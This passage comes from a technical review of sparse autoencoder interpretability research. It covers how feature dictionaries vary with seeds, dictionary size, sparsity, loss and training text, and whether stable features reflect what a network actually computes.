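|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Saturday to Wednesday | 60° | Sunday to Thursday |
| 120° | Tuesday to Friday | 180° | Wednesday to Saturday |
| 240° | Thursday to Sunday | 300° | Friday to Tuesday |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every day exactly with at most two atoms. Their average L1 penalties are 1.64 and 1.66, and would be equal if the activations filled the circle evenly. But the closest atoms across the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart (cosine 0.5), so no feature has a match at a cosine threshold of 0.7.

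With seven atoms, one per day, each input needs only one atom and the penalty falls to 1. If the activations lie at exactly seven points, this dictionary is identifiable, by the earlier argument about lines through the origin. A property that varies continuously around a circle, such as hue, has no such special points. For n equally spaced atoms on an evenly filled circle, the average penalty is tan(π/n)/(π/n), which is 1.65 for three atoms and 1.07 for seven. Adding atoms lowers the penalty, but rotating the whole set leaves it unchanged, so the penalty does not determine where on the circle the atoms go.

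### Measuring a subspace

To compare subspaces, we need to measure how many dimensions a set of atoms occupies and how much of one set lies in the subspace of another. Both measures use the singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the atoms' total squared length lies along each. The square root of that amount is the direction's singular value σ.

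Effective rank counts the dimensions but gives less weight to those that the atoms barely use. If pₖ is the share of σₖ in the sum of all singular values, then

effective rank = exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …)

The three atoms of dictionary A have two equal singular values, so their effective rank is 2. Singular values of 2, 1 and 1 would give an effective rank of 2.83.

For the overlap, take the first r directions from run A and let P be the matrix that projects onto the subspace they span. If the columns of X are the atoms from run B, then

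overlap = ‖PX‖² / ‖X‖²

This is the average share of the squared length of B's atoms that lies in A's subspace. For the two day-of-the-week dictionaries, the overlap is 1 with r = 2, even though no atoms match. A random plane in 768 dimensions would contain about 0.3 percent (2/768) of the squared length on average.

### The subspaces of unstable atoms in GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues applied these measures to their 96 SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2 and grouped the atoms by reappearance probability. They compared sets of equal size because effective rank tends to grow with the number of atoms. The table gives effective rank as a share of the 768 dimensions.

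| Share of the other 95 runs with a match | Effective rank / 768 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.587 |
| At most 5% | 0.649 |
| At least 95% | 0.808 |
| All | 0.804 |

Unstable atoms thus occupy 20 to 27 percent fewer dimensions than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that this may reflect known low-dimensional structure in transformers, such as attention outputs that use only part of the available space. An effective rank of 0.649 still corresponds to about 500 dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of the plane in the example.

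They then tested whether the region is the same in every run. A linear classifier trained to recognize one run's unstable atoms from their directions worked almost as well on another run's atoms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable atoms it finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct, leveled off at 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the definition of unstable. Labeling every atom unstable would score only about 0.2. For any r, the subspace spanned by one run's first r directions also captured nearly as much of another run's unstable atoms as the other run's own first r directions did.

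The comparison with a run's own directions is important because a random subspace of 500 dimensions would contain 65 percent of any set of atoms on average. Even so, a shared region may not contain shared features. Atoms that fit noise would tend to point in the directions where other atoms leave the most variation unexplained, and these directions could be similar in every run because all the SAEs learned from the same activation vectors. Measuring the overlap for SAEs trained on a network with random weights would help separate the two explanations.

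### A synthetic test with 20 features in a plane

To check whether a shared subspace can make features unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight features, all with weight 1. The researchers then trained TopK SAEs on the data with several seeds. The atoms matched to the 80 ordinary features reappeared in almost every run and were nearly parallel to the true directions. Those matched to the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and were less closely aligned with the true directions. Other choices of sparsity and subspace dimension gave the same pattern.

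The uniqueness theorems help explain this. As in the earlier example of three atoms in a plane, the spark condition fails once an input may contain two features. If Gerasimov and colleagues drew the eight features uniformly from the 100, about half of the inputs contained at least two features from the plane. An SAE can reconstruct the sum of those features without recovering each one.

Rotation within the plane is probably only part of the explanation. At the usual threshold of 0.7, an atom matches any other within about 46 degrees on either side, which covers a quarter of the plane. If another run had 20 atoms at random angles in the plane, the chance that at least one fell in that range would be more than 99 percent. If the synthetic test used the same threshold, many of the learned atoms must point partly out of the plane. This is plausible because three atoms are enough to cover a plane,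 which leaves the others free to represent combinations with ordinary features. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the learned atoms for the 20 features have a lower effective rank than the others and that their subspaces overlap more than random ones, but the atoms do not form exactly the same plane in every run.

Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the true directions from the reconstruction errors. Suppose an input contains several ordinary features and one feature g from the plane, and the SAE reconstructs the ordinary ones correctly but uses a wrong atom, ĝ, for g. The error is then g − ĝ, and adding ĝ back gives g. They did this calculation for inputs with exactly one active unstable atom, grouped the results into 20 clusters, and replaced the unstable atoms with the cluster centers, which were much closer to the true features. But the method requires knowing how many features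 are in the plane, and retraining the encoder with the new atoms did not improve explained variance.

Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that confinement to a small subspace is enough to make features unstable. They acknowledge that confinement may not cause every unstable feature in a real language model.

### Why single atoms split larger features

In both examples the SAE has to describe a plane using atoms that each represent one direction. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every SAE is built on an assumption about how a network encodes concepts, which limits the concepts it can detect. Bhalla and colleagues generalize the usual assumption of one direction per feature. They describe an activation vector as a sum of points from a few manifolds, which are low-dimensional shapes such as circles. An ordinary feature is the special case in which the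 shape is a ray.

They distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent a manifold:

- In capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the manifold's subspace and represents every point on it.
- In shattering, each atom is active on a separate part of the manifold, as when each day has its own atom.
- In dilution, many atoms with overlapping active regions share the manifold, and no small group is enough to represent it.

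On synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, TopK SAEs with few active atoms shattered the manifolds, those with an intermediate number came closest to capturing them, and those with many diluted them. SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B mostly showed dilution. Explained variance kept improving as Bhalla and colleagues added atoms well beyond the number of dimensions a manifold needed. Among the features for calendar years, some were active once every ten years, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

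Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how many atoms this splitting requires. Suppose a feature of length t varies in every direction within some part of a subspace with D dimensions, and the SAE may use at most k atoms for it. If k is smaller than D, the number of atoms needed to keep the error below ε is at least

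C · (t/ε)^((D − k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. For a circle of radius 1 and one active atom with a nonnegative weight, an error of at most 0.1 requires 32 atoms and an error of at most 0.01 requires 315. If two atoms may be active at once, three atoms are enough for an error of zero.

Even when the SAE could use enough atoms at once, an L1 penalty still favors extra atoms, including for inputs that don't lie exactly along them. Suppose the basis is (1, 0) and (0, 1), the penalty is 0.1 per unit of weight, and the reconstruction loss is half the squared error. For the vector (0.6, 0.8), the best weights are 0.5 and 0.7, because the penalty shrinks each by 0.1. This leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1). If the atom (0.71, 0.71) is added, a small weight on it lowers the reconstruction loss by about 0.14 per unit of weight and raises the penalty by 0.1, so the total loss falls. Dalili and Mahdavi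 prove that when the data fill a sphere evenly, adding any direction in the subspace that is not already in the basis lowers the average loss, provided the penalty is not too large.

Dalili and Mahdavi note that this second result assumes the best possible codes and does not cover TopK SAEs. They tested TopK on synthetic data in which each input combined four features, with up to 16 dimensions each. With 64 active atoms, the SAE used about 32 atoms for a 16-dimensional feature, as expected with two opposite atoms per dimension. With 32 active atoms, it used 647, but explained variance within those features' subspaces fell from 93 to 47 percent. The SAE was therefore both splitting the features and representing them poorly.

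Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain why dictionaries differ between runs, since many sets of atoms can cover the same shape. They compared different types of SAE rather than SAEs trained with different seeds. The atoms pointed in quite different directions, but the SAEs' codes arranged the points on a given manifold similarly. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any SAE that reconstructs the activations accurately must preserve the manifold's shape in some form.

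If a manifold is spread over many atoms, an interpreter has to find the ones that belong together. The atoms' directions are a poor guide, since two atoms that span a plane can be at right angles. Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping atoms by the inputs on which they are active. They used an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to estimate how strongly each pair of atoms tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for the other atoms. Either tendency can indicate a shared manifold, because atoms that capture it are active together and atoms that shatter it are active on different inputs. The method found groups for temperature, color and political bias, and one for uncertainty in scientific measurements that they had not been looking for. They consider it a workaround, because atoms that take part in several manifolds make the groups less distinct.

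### SAEs whose units are subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, the subspace-aware SAE (SASA), learns groups of atoms instead of single ones. For each input, the encoder computes a small vector of weights for every group. The SAE keeps all the weights in the s groups whose vectors have the largest norms and sets the rest to zero. Because the weights in a group may be negative, a group of two atoms can represent the whole circle of days. A penalty on each group's reconstruction matrix shrinks dimensions that the group does not need.

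The directions inside a group are still ambiguous, as they are in a dictionary without sparsity. Rotating a group's atoms within their subspace, and its encoder to match, changes neither the loss nor the choice of active groups. It also leaves the subspace unchanged, which is now the unit of interpretation. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the subspace can be recovered exactly when the data come from a single feature and fill a sphere evenly. If the groups are large enough, one group is active per input and the penalty is small enough, every best solution uses only one group, which spans exactly the feature's subspace. They have not extended the proof to inputs that combine several features.

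For layer 7 of GPT-2, the researchers trained a SASA with 4,096 groups of six atoms and 20 active groups per input, and compared it with ordinary SAEs that had the same number of atoms and active weights. They tested how well a few selected atoms could identify which member of a family of concepts was present, such as which weekday a token names. One SASA group was right 86.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 68.9 percent for up to six atoms from the best ordinary SAE. However, SASA reconstructed the activations less accurately. On a scale where 100 percent means that replacing the activations with their reconstructions does not affect next-word prediction, SASA scored 98.7 percent and a TopK SAE scored 99.6 percent.

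Dalili and Mahdavi give explained variance only for comparisons with published SAEs, whose settings differ from SASA's. For GPT-2, SASA explained 98.8 percent of the variance and the published SAE 99.1 percent, but SASA had half as many atoms and half as much training data. For Mistral-7B, SASA explained 98.6 percent, compared with 96.7 percent for an SAE with twice as many atoms.

In Mistral-7B, one group contained the months as a complete ring in calendar order. Removing the weekday group's subspace from the activation at an earlier weekday name lowered the probability of a weekday as the next word from 90 to 45 percent, so the network uses information in this group. Dalili and Mahdavi trained several SASAs with different seeds, but they report how scores like these varied. Matching the groups from different runs by the overlap of their subspaces could show whether SASA also makes dictionaries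 more repeatable.

### Pooling the stable features of several runs

A pooled dictionary keeps individual atoms but selects those that recur across several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues went through the atoms of several SAEs and added each to a pool unless the pool already contained an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They then built new SAEs from the 16,384 atoms with the highest reappearance probabilities and trained them briefly, on about 2 million tokens. A modest number of source SAEs was enough to produce a dictionary of mostly stable features.

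After this training, the new dictionary had nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary TopK SAE, which reaches 0.892 at this layer. A dictionary of the least reproducible atoms did worse than even an SAE trained from random starting weights on the same number of tokens. On the SAEBench tests, the pooled dictionary scored slightly higher than an ordinary SAE on sparse probing (0.673 vs. 0.656) and slightly lower on targeted probe perturbation (0.090 vs. 0.107).

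Gerasimov and colleagues contrast their pooling method with the ensembles that Gadgil, Lin and Lee proposed in 2025. The simplest ensemble joins the complete dictionaries of several runs, so it keeps unstable atoms and near-duplicates and grows with every run. Pooling keeps the dictionary at its original size.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to make a single run more stable by changing how they measured reconstruction error. Unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, so they may lie in directions to which squared error gives little weight. The researchers therefore gave more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little, as measuring the error in whitened units would. Stability improved, but explained variance fell substantially. Some loss was to be expected, because explained variance is still calculated from the error in the original units.

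Pooling avoids this loss, but it does not determine which directions to use in an ambiguous subspace. If every run covers a subspace with different atoms, each atom has a low reappearance probability, so the selection leaves most of them out. Further training can reintroduce atoms with low reappearance probabilities. In one example, every selected feature had a probability of at least about 0.3 before the final training, but some had lower probabilities afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction. They also stress that their result depends on combining several runs and does not show that a single run could be as stable without reconstructing the activations less accurately.

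## How features change with dictionary size, sparsity and training data

Paulo and Belrose changed only the seed between runs. A researcher who trains an SAE also chooses how many atoms it has, how many can be active at once, which loss it minimizes and which text the network reads. Changing one of these settings can change the features, even if runs that differ only in seed agree. The features would then still depend on the researcher's choices, much as ancestral populations depend on the choice of K.

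### Stitching dictionaries together

Features often split when a dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger SAE, three features took its place: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. This raises the question of whether ever larger dictionaries would approach a final list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call the units on such a list canonical if they are unique (there is no alternative list), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit consists of smaller ones).

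They tested completeness by stitching SAEs of different sizes together. They trained eight ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the number of atoms each time from 768 to 98,304. One can add an atom from a larger SAE to a smaller SAE's sum, using the weight the larger SAE gives it. If the squared error falls, the atom carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE probably represented this information already, and the sum now contains it twice.

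Testing every combination of atoms would take too much compute, so Leask and colleagues added the atoms of the 1,536-atom SAE to the 768-atom SAE one at a time. Atoms whose cosine similarity to every atom in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to lower the error, while the rest tended to raise it. They therefore treated atoms below this threshold as new and atoms above it as replacements. To decide which atoms a replacement should displace, they linked every pair of atoms across the two dictionaries with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and swapped each connected group as a whole. When a feature splits, for example, two atoms from the larger SAE replace one from the smaller.

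Of the 1,536 atoms, 657 (43 percent) were new. Between SAEs of the same size, only 6 percent of atoms fell below the threshold, so ordinary variation between runs cannot explain the difference. One new atom responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest atoms in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with it. When this atom is active, squared error is higher than on other inputs by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and by 0.29 in the larger one.

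Adding all the new atoms lowered the smaller SAE's error by almost 10 percent. The larger SAE's error is 18 percent lower (2.22 compared with 2.72), so the new atoms account for about half the gap and the swaps must account for the rest. The paper's main text also reports that swaps lower the error on average, although according to a caption in the appendix they generally raise it. Both could be true if most swaps raise the error slightly and a few lower it a lot.

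Leask and colleagues repeated these steps to move gradually from 768 to 12,288 atoms. The method also worked for two Gemma-2-2B SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 atoms, though they had to lower the threshold to 0.4.

Stitching shows that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, but it cannot show that every SAE must be. There was no sign of completeness in the range tested, as the last doubling, to 98,304 atoms, still lowered the error by 6 percent.

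### Splitting atoms into further atoms

Some replacement atoms were close to several atoms in the smaller SAE, which splitting alone does not explain. Leask and colleagues suspected that these atoms were compositions. Suppose every input is one of three shapes in one of three colors. Six atoms, one for each shape and each color, can describe every input if two are active at once. With nine atoms, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one needs to be active per input. A sparsity penalty can favor the combinations, as in the toy experiment with shapes and colors, but the dictionary must be large enough to include them.

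To look for such compositions, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 atoms of its own and used four of them on average to reconstruct each original atom, explaining 55 percent of the variance. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5 percent of a random atom, so the original atoms share a lot of structure.

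Many of the decompositions make sense. The atom for Albert Einstein was a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The atom for the Android operating system combined mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of an atom's components and asked it to choose the atom's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 atoms, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

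The meta-SAE's atoms also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each one with the closest atom from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. So an atom in a large dictionary is approximately a sum of atoms from a small one.

However, the approximation leaves out 45 percent of the variance, and this remainder may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The decomposition also doesn't show that the network builds the concept from these parts. Even if a network represented Einstein as a single unit, it might place him near other physicists because similar words follow their names. The experiment is good evidence that the atoms of large SAEs can be broken down further as directions, but it cannot determine which level of description the network uses.

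### Whether size is only a matter of resolution

One could reply that SAEs of different sizes describe the same structure at different resolutions, like maps at different scales. This has some support. Leask and colleagues recall that when Bricken and colleagues plotted atoms from SAEs of different sizes together in two dimensions, atoms for related concepts lay close together. The gradual path from 768 to 12,288 atoms also suggests that the dictionaries have much in common. New atoms alone do not refute the reply, since a smaller dictionary can leave out detail and still be accurate.

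The comparison with maps works for features that split, such as base64, but not for atoms that combine several features from the smaller dictionary. Each village on a map belongs to one county, so a detailed map determines the coarser one. "Blue square", however, belongs equally to "blue" and to "square". The nine combinations can be grouped by color or by shape, and the list of nine atoms does not determine which grouping a smaller SAE should use. A larger SAE may also lack a separate atom for a feature that the smaller SAE had.

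Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In their tests, the size that gave the most accurate predictions from a single atom depended on the data set. Scores on targeted probe perturbation, one of the SAEBench tests, generally fell as the dictionary grew. But Chanin concludes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, at their standard settings, should not be used to evaluate SAEs. That conclusion weakens the finding about dictionary size, as well as the comparisons of whitened and unwhitened SAEs on these two tests.

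### Features with unexpected gaps

Splitting is fairly harmless if the new features together cover the same inputs as the old one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, where one feature responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to those starting with an uppercase "L". Absorption is more troublesome because the general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover, as the "dog" feature did on labradors.

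Chanin and colleagues studied this with spelling, where the right answer is always known. They prompted the model for the first letter of words and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to detect each letter from the activations. They then looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe. In one Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 atoms at layer 3, feature 6510 responds to most tokens that start with "S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. But it is inactive on the token "short", even though the probe detects the letter and the model can spell the word.

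Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its atom has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the cosine for feature 6510. But its weight on "short" is about five times feature 6510's usual weight, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 usually does.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether this contribution matters by measuring how far the model scored the correct letter above the others. Removing feature 1085 changed this gap far more than removing any other feature. When they first deleted the probe's direction from the feature's atom, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" part of an atom that appears to represent only the word "short".

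Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption using an SAE with four atoms and four known features at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

SAEs with few active atoms tended to have first-letter features that were usually right when active but missed many words. With more active atoms, the features missed fewer words but were more often active on the wrong ones. No SAE matched the probes. Comparing atoms by cosine similarity would not reveal such gaps.

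### Too few active atoms

Absorption keeps the reconstruction exact and lowers the sparsity penalty. A limit on the number of active atoms creates an incentive to mix features that tend to occur together, because mixing them can lower the SAE's reconstruction error.

Suppose two features, A and B, are at right angles and each has its own atom, but only one atom may be active per input. Half of the inputs that contain B also contain A, and both features have strength 1. If B's atom points exactly along B, the squared error is 0 when B occurs alone and 1 when both occur, for an average of 0.5. Turning the atom about 32 degrees toward A lowers the average to 0.19, so the SAE reconstructs these inputs better with an atom that no longer matches B.

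In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that training can mix correlated features even when the limit on active atoms is only slightly too low. They generated data from five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the others. An SAE with an average of two active atoms recovered all five. For a second SAE, they lowered the limit to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, so any change had to come from the loss. The atoms for the other four features all turned toward the feature they were correlated with. When the correlations were negative instead, the atoms turned away from it.

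The effect grows as the gap widens. For 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average, an SAE limited to five active atoms had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers who choose between SAEs by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct one. A limit of 18 also produced mixed atoms but left many correct, whereas a limit of five affected every atom.

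Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for a suitable limit without knowing the true features by measuring how strongly activations project onto atoms that should be irrelevant to them. If each atom represents one rare feature, most of these projections should be near zero. Many more inputs project onto atoms that mix several features. In the example with 50 features, this measure was lowest at the true value of 11.

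In SAEs with 32,768 atoms for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the measure rose sharply below about 200 active atoms. Performance on more than 100 classification tasks peaked near the same point. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active atoms, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

There are reasons to be cautious about a single correct number of active atoms. The synthetic data had more dimensions than features, so they did not include superposition. In Gemma-2-2B, some atoms seemed cleaner and others more mixed in an SAE with 750 active atoms than in one with 200, so different features may need different limits. First-letter features in the Gemma Scope SAEs were best at about 25 to 50 active atoms in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, well below 200.

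The most repeatable setting may not be the most accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK features became more stable across seeds as k fell from 80 to 32. If the right value of k is closer to 200, the most stable SAEs in that comparison were also those whose training most strongly favored mixing features.

### What the encoder and the loss assume

SAEs with the same number of atoms and similar sparsity can differ in the kinds of concept they can represent. Hindupur and colleagues derive this from the region of activation space in which an atom is active. In a ReLU SAE, atom i is active where wᵢ·x + bᵢ is above zero, where wᵢ is its row of the encoder matrix, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves this boundary but keeps it flat. In either case, an atom can be active on exactly the inputs that contain a concept only if a flat boundary separates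 those inputs from all others.

An atom whose active region has a single flat boundary cannot isolate the middle of three clusters in a row, because any such region that contains the middle cluster's center also contains the center of at least one outer cluster. A TopK atom competes with the others, which gives its region a more flexible shape, but Hindupur and colleagues argue that TopK still requires concepts to lie in different directions from the origin. Because k is fixed, TopK also allows the same number of atoms for a concept that varies along one dimension as for one that varies along 20.

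*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, a summary of work by Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), describes tests of both limitations. On two-dimensional clusters, the best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms had low F1 scores for a cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest, and TopK also did poorly. In a test with clusters in 128-dimensional space, TopK poorly reconstructed clusters with more than k dimensions, while ReLU and JumpReLU partly adapted the number of active atoms to each cluster.

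Their own design, SpaDE, scored well on both separable and inseparable clusters. It gives each atom a point in activation space and computes the weights from the distances between the input and these points. The weights are nonnegative, mostly zero and sum to 1. Bhalla and colleagues describe this as treating concepts as points instead of directions.

These synthetic clusters show that the failures can occur, but they don't show how common the failures are in language models. A ReLU SAE may also reconstruct the middle cluster well by using several atoms, so it fails only if we expect one atom per concept. SpaDE itself assumes that activations close to each other belong to the same concept.

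Features also depend on the training loss. An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), compared three versions of ReLU SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layer 6. The ordinary version minimized the error in the activations. The end-to-end version put the reconstruction back into the network and minimized the change in its next-token probabilities. The third version did the same but was also trained to preserve the activations in later layers. All three had an L1 penalty. The table compares SAEs that made the network's predictions worse by similar amounts.

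| What the SAE tries to preserve | Active atoms per input | Atoms in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed more atoms, and its atoms were closer to their nearest neighbors in the same dictionary, which suggests more splitting. Some of its fine distinctions probably helped to reconstruct the activations but made little difference to the output. The version trained only on the output produced quite different activations in later layers, so it may reach the right output by a route that the original network does not take. Adding the later activations to the loss was meant to prevent this. The features of the output-only version were also not robust across seeds.

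### Training text

An SAE learns from the activations that its training text produces, so the same network can yield different dictionaries for different texts. In the earlier example of two features in a plane, the best pair of atoms depended on how often the features occurred together, which can differ between collections of text. Dorrell's tests of a GPT-2 SAE on French, German and code suggest that these differences matter in practice.

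Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tested how the training text affects agreement between seeds. They suspected that SAEs become unstable when the text is unlike the network's training data. To approximate that data, they had the network generate text from only a beginning-of-sequence token. They then trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on this text, and another two on each of three collections of instructions and answers. The table shows the share of features with a one-to-one match at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

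| Training text | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by the same model | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

For Pythia-2.8B, text generated by the model itself gave the most stable features, while text generated by the smaller Pythia model gave a stability of only 22.9 percent. For Pythia-1.4B, only FLAN clearly changed stability. Each condition had two seeds, so differences of a tenth of a percentage point are not meaningful.

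Results from ordinary web text fit this explanation less well. In five other models, SAEs trained on the model's own text were less stable than those trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection, and in four of the five they were also less stable than those trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what the models learned, while the generated text began with too narrow a range of words. Variety may therefore matter as much as familiarity. Most of these SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, so longer training might change the ranking.

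Cho and colleagues called a feature fake if it was active on more than 10 percent of random token sequences. Training on the model's own text produced a smaller share of fake features in five of seven models. SAEs trained on FineWeb preserved the network's predictions less well across different test texts than SAEs trained on generated text, even where the FineWeb features were more stable.

These experiments compare SAEs trained with different seeds on the same collection of text, so they do not measure how many features two collections share. To find out, one could train several SAEs on each collection and check whether features match less often between collections than within them. Without the comparison within each collection, a low match rate between collections could be due to the choice of seed.

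## Whether a stable feature is one the network uses

The features an SAE learns vary with its seed, its settings and its training text, which suggests that they belong to the SAE and not to the network. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The network computes with a definite set of features.
2. A correct method finds this set every time.
3. SAEs trained with different seeds find different sets.
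4. Therefore, SAE features are not the ones the network computes with.

Knowing whether a feature appears in every run is not enough to determine whether the network uses it.

### The argument from instability

Experiments with different random seeds support the third premise for only part of each dictionary. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, about half of the features appeared in nearly every run, even though the dictionaries as a whole differed. The argument therefore does not apply to those features.

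A correct method may also find only some of the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some features thousands of times more frequent than others. A TopK SAE with the right number of atoms and active atoms recovered 43 percent of the features. Three other types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 percent, although all four explained 71 percent of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were frequent ones. If two runs found different rarer features, their dictionaries would disagree even if every feature in both were real.

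This could account for the results of Paulo and Belrose, but only if the network has very many features. In Pythia, they found that two runs shared 42 percent of their features, and that 35 percent of a run's features had no match in any of the eight other runs. These figures fit if about 38 percent of a run's features appear in every run and each of the others has a 7 percent chance of appearing in any given run. Each run would then draw about 20,000 of these other features from a pool of roughly 290,000. Superposition may allow this many directions in 768 dimensions, but there is no independent evidence for such a pool.

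Some of the features that a second run lacked were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when it was active. The feature paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. On average, features that appeared in more runs had better descriptions, but Paulo and Belrose conclude that a single run probably misses some interpretable features.

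The first premise, that the network has one definite set of features, is also uncertain, because different parts of a network can read the same activations along different directions. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds the two coordinates of a plane, so it receives 9 from the activation vector (5, 4). A dictionary with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) describes this as 5 from one atom and 4 from the other. In a dictionary with atoms (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the weights are 6.36 and 0.71, and the neuron receives all 9 from the first atom. Both descriptions are correct for every input, but the second is simpler. For a neuron that reads only the first coordinate, the first dictionary is simpler. If the layer contains both neurons, neither dictionary is simpler for both.

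### What researchers conclude from instability

Paulo and Belrose's conclusion is more cautious than the argument's. Some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a network and use the list to check, for example, that the network never lies. Paulo and Belrose point out that this presupposes a unique, objective decomposition. They regard SAE features as a useful way to divide activation space into categories, which researchers can then divide further, not as a complete and universal list of what the network uses. The seed experiments are good evidence against treating one dictionary as a complete list, but they don't rule out that some SAE features are the network's own.

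Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement on real data is difficult, but object to treating low agreement as inevitable, since their best SAEs reached an average similarity of about 0.80. They argue that stable features make even a merely useful decomposition more useful, because researchers can reuse their interpretations instead of labeling thousands of features again after each run. They consider single runs good enough for exploration, but want a measured level of consistency for claims about causes or safety. They also argue that circuits, groups of components that carry out a computation together, are hard to validate when built from features that change between runs.

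That last point may be too strong. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, even when the components implementing it changed. An explanation can therefore be stable at the level of the algorithm while its parts are not, much as unstable features can lie in a repeatable subspace.

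Nelson and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that if two SAEs suggest different candidate mechanisms for the same network, the mechanisms cannot both be correct. This holds if each candidate is a claim about the only directions that later layers read, but not for the two descriptions of the neuron above, which always predict the same input to it.

Nelson and colleagues also make a weaker claim, that SAEs that disagree with each other cannot all be correct. This holds for individual directions. If two atoms each have a cosine of 0.95 with the same true direction, they are at most 36 degrees apart, so their cosine with each other is at least 0.80 and they would count as a match. If a feature has no match in another run, at most one of the two runs can have found the true direction that accurately.

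A more stable dictionary does not necessarily describe the network better. On Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues' AbsTopK SAEs had more consistent atoms and codes than their TopK SAEs. But when they replaced the network's activations with reconstructions, its prediction loss was 4.004 for AbsTopK and 3.974 for TopK. Sparse probing accuracy was 0.906 for AbsTopK and 0.909 for TopK. These differences are small, but the more stable SAE did not do better on either measure.

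### A network that draws animals

A feature could recur in every run without being a unit of the network's computation. Suppose a network draws whatever animal the user asks for. Its first half converts the request into fifty numbers for attributes such as furriness, size and tail length. Its second half draws the animal using only these numbers, so no part of that half computes with "giraffe" or "elephant".

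Suppose we now train an SAE on activations from the second half, using requests for 1,000 different animals. If an animal's activation vector has length 1 and all fifty attributes are equally strong, a dictionary of attributes needs fifty weights of 0.14, for an L1 penalty of 7.07. A dictionary with one atom per animal needs a single weight of 1, for a penalty of 1. An SAE with enough atoms would therefore learn atoms for "giraffe" and "elephant" rather than for their attributes.

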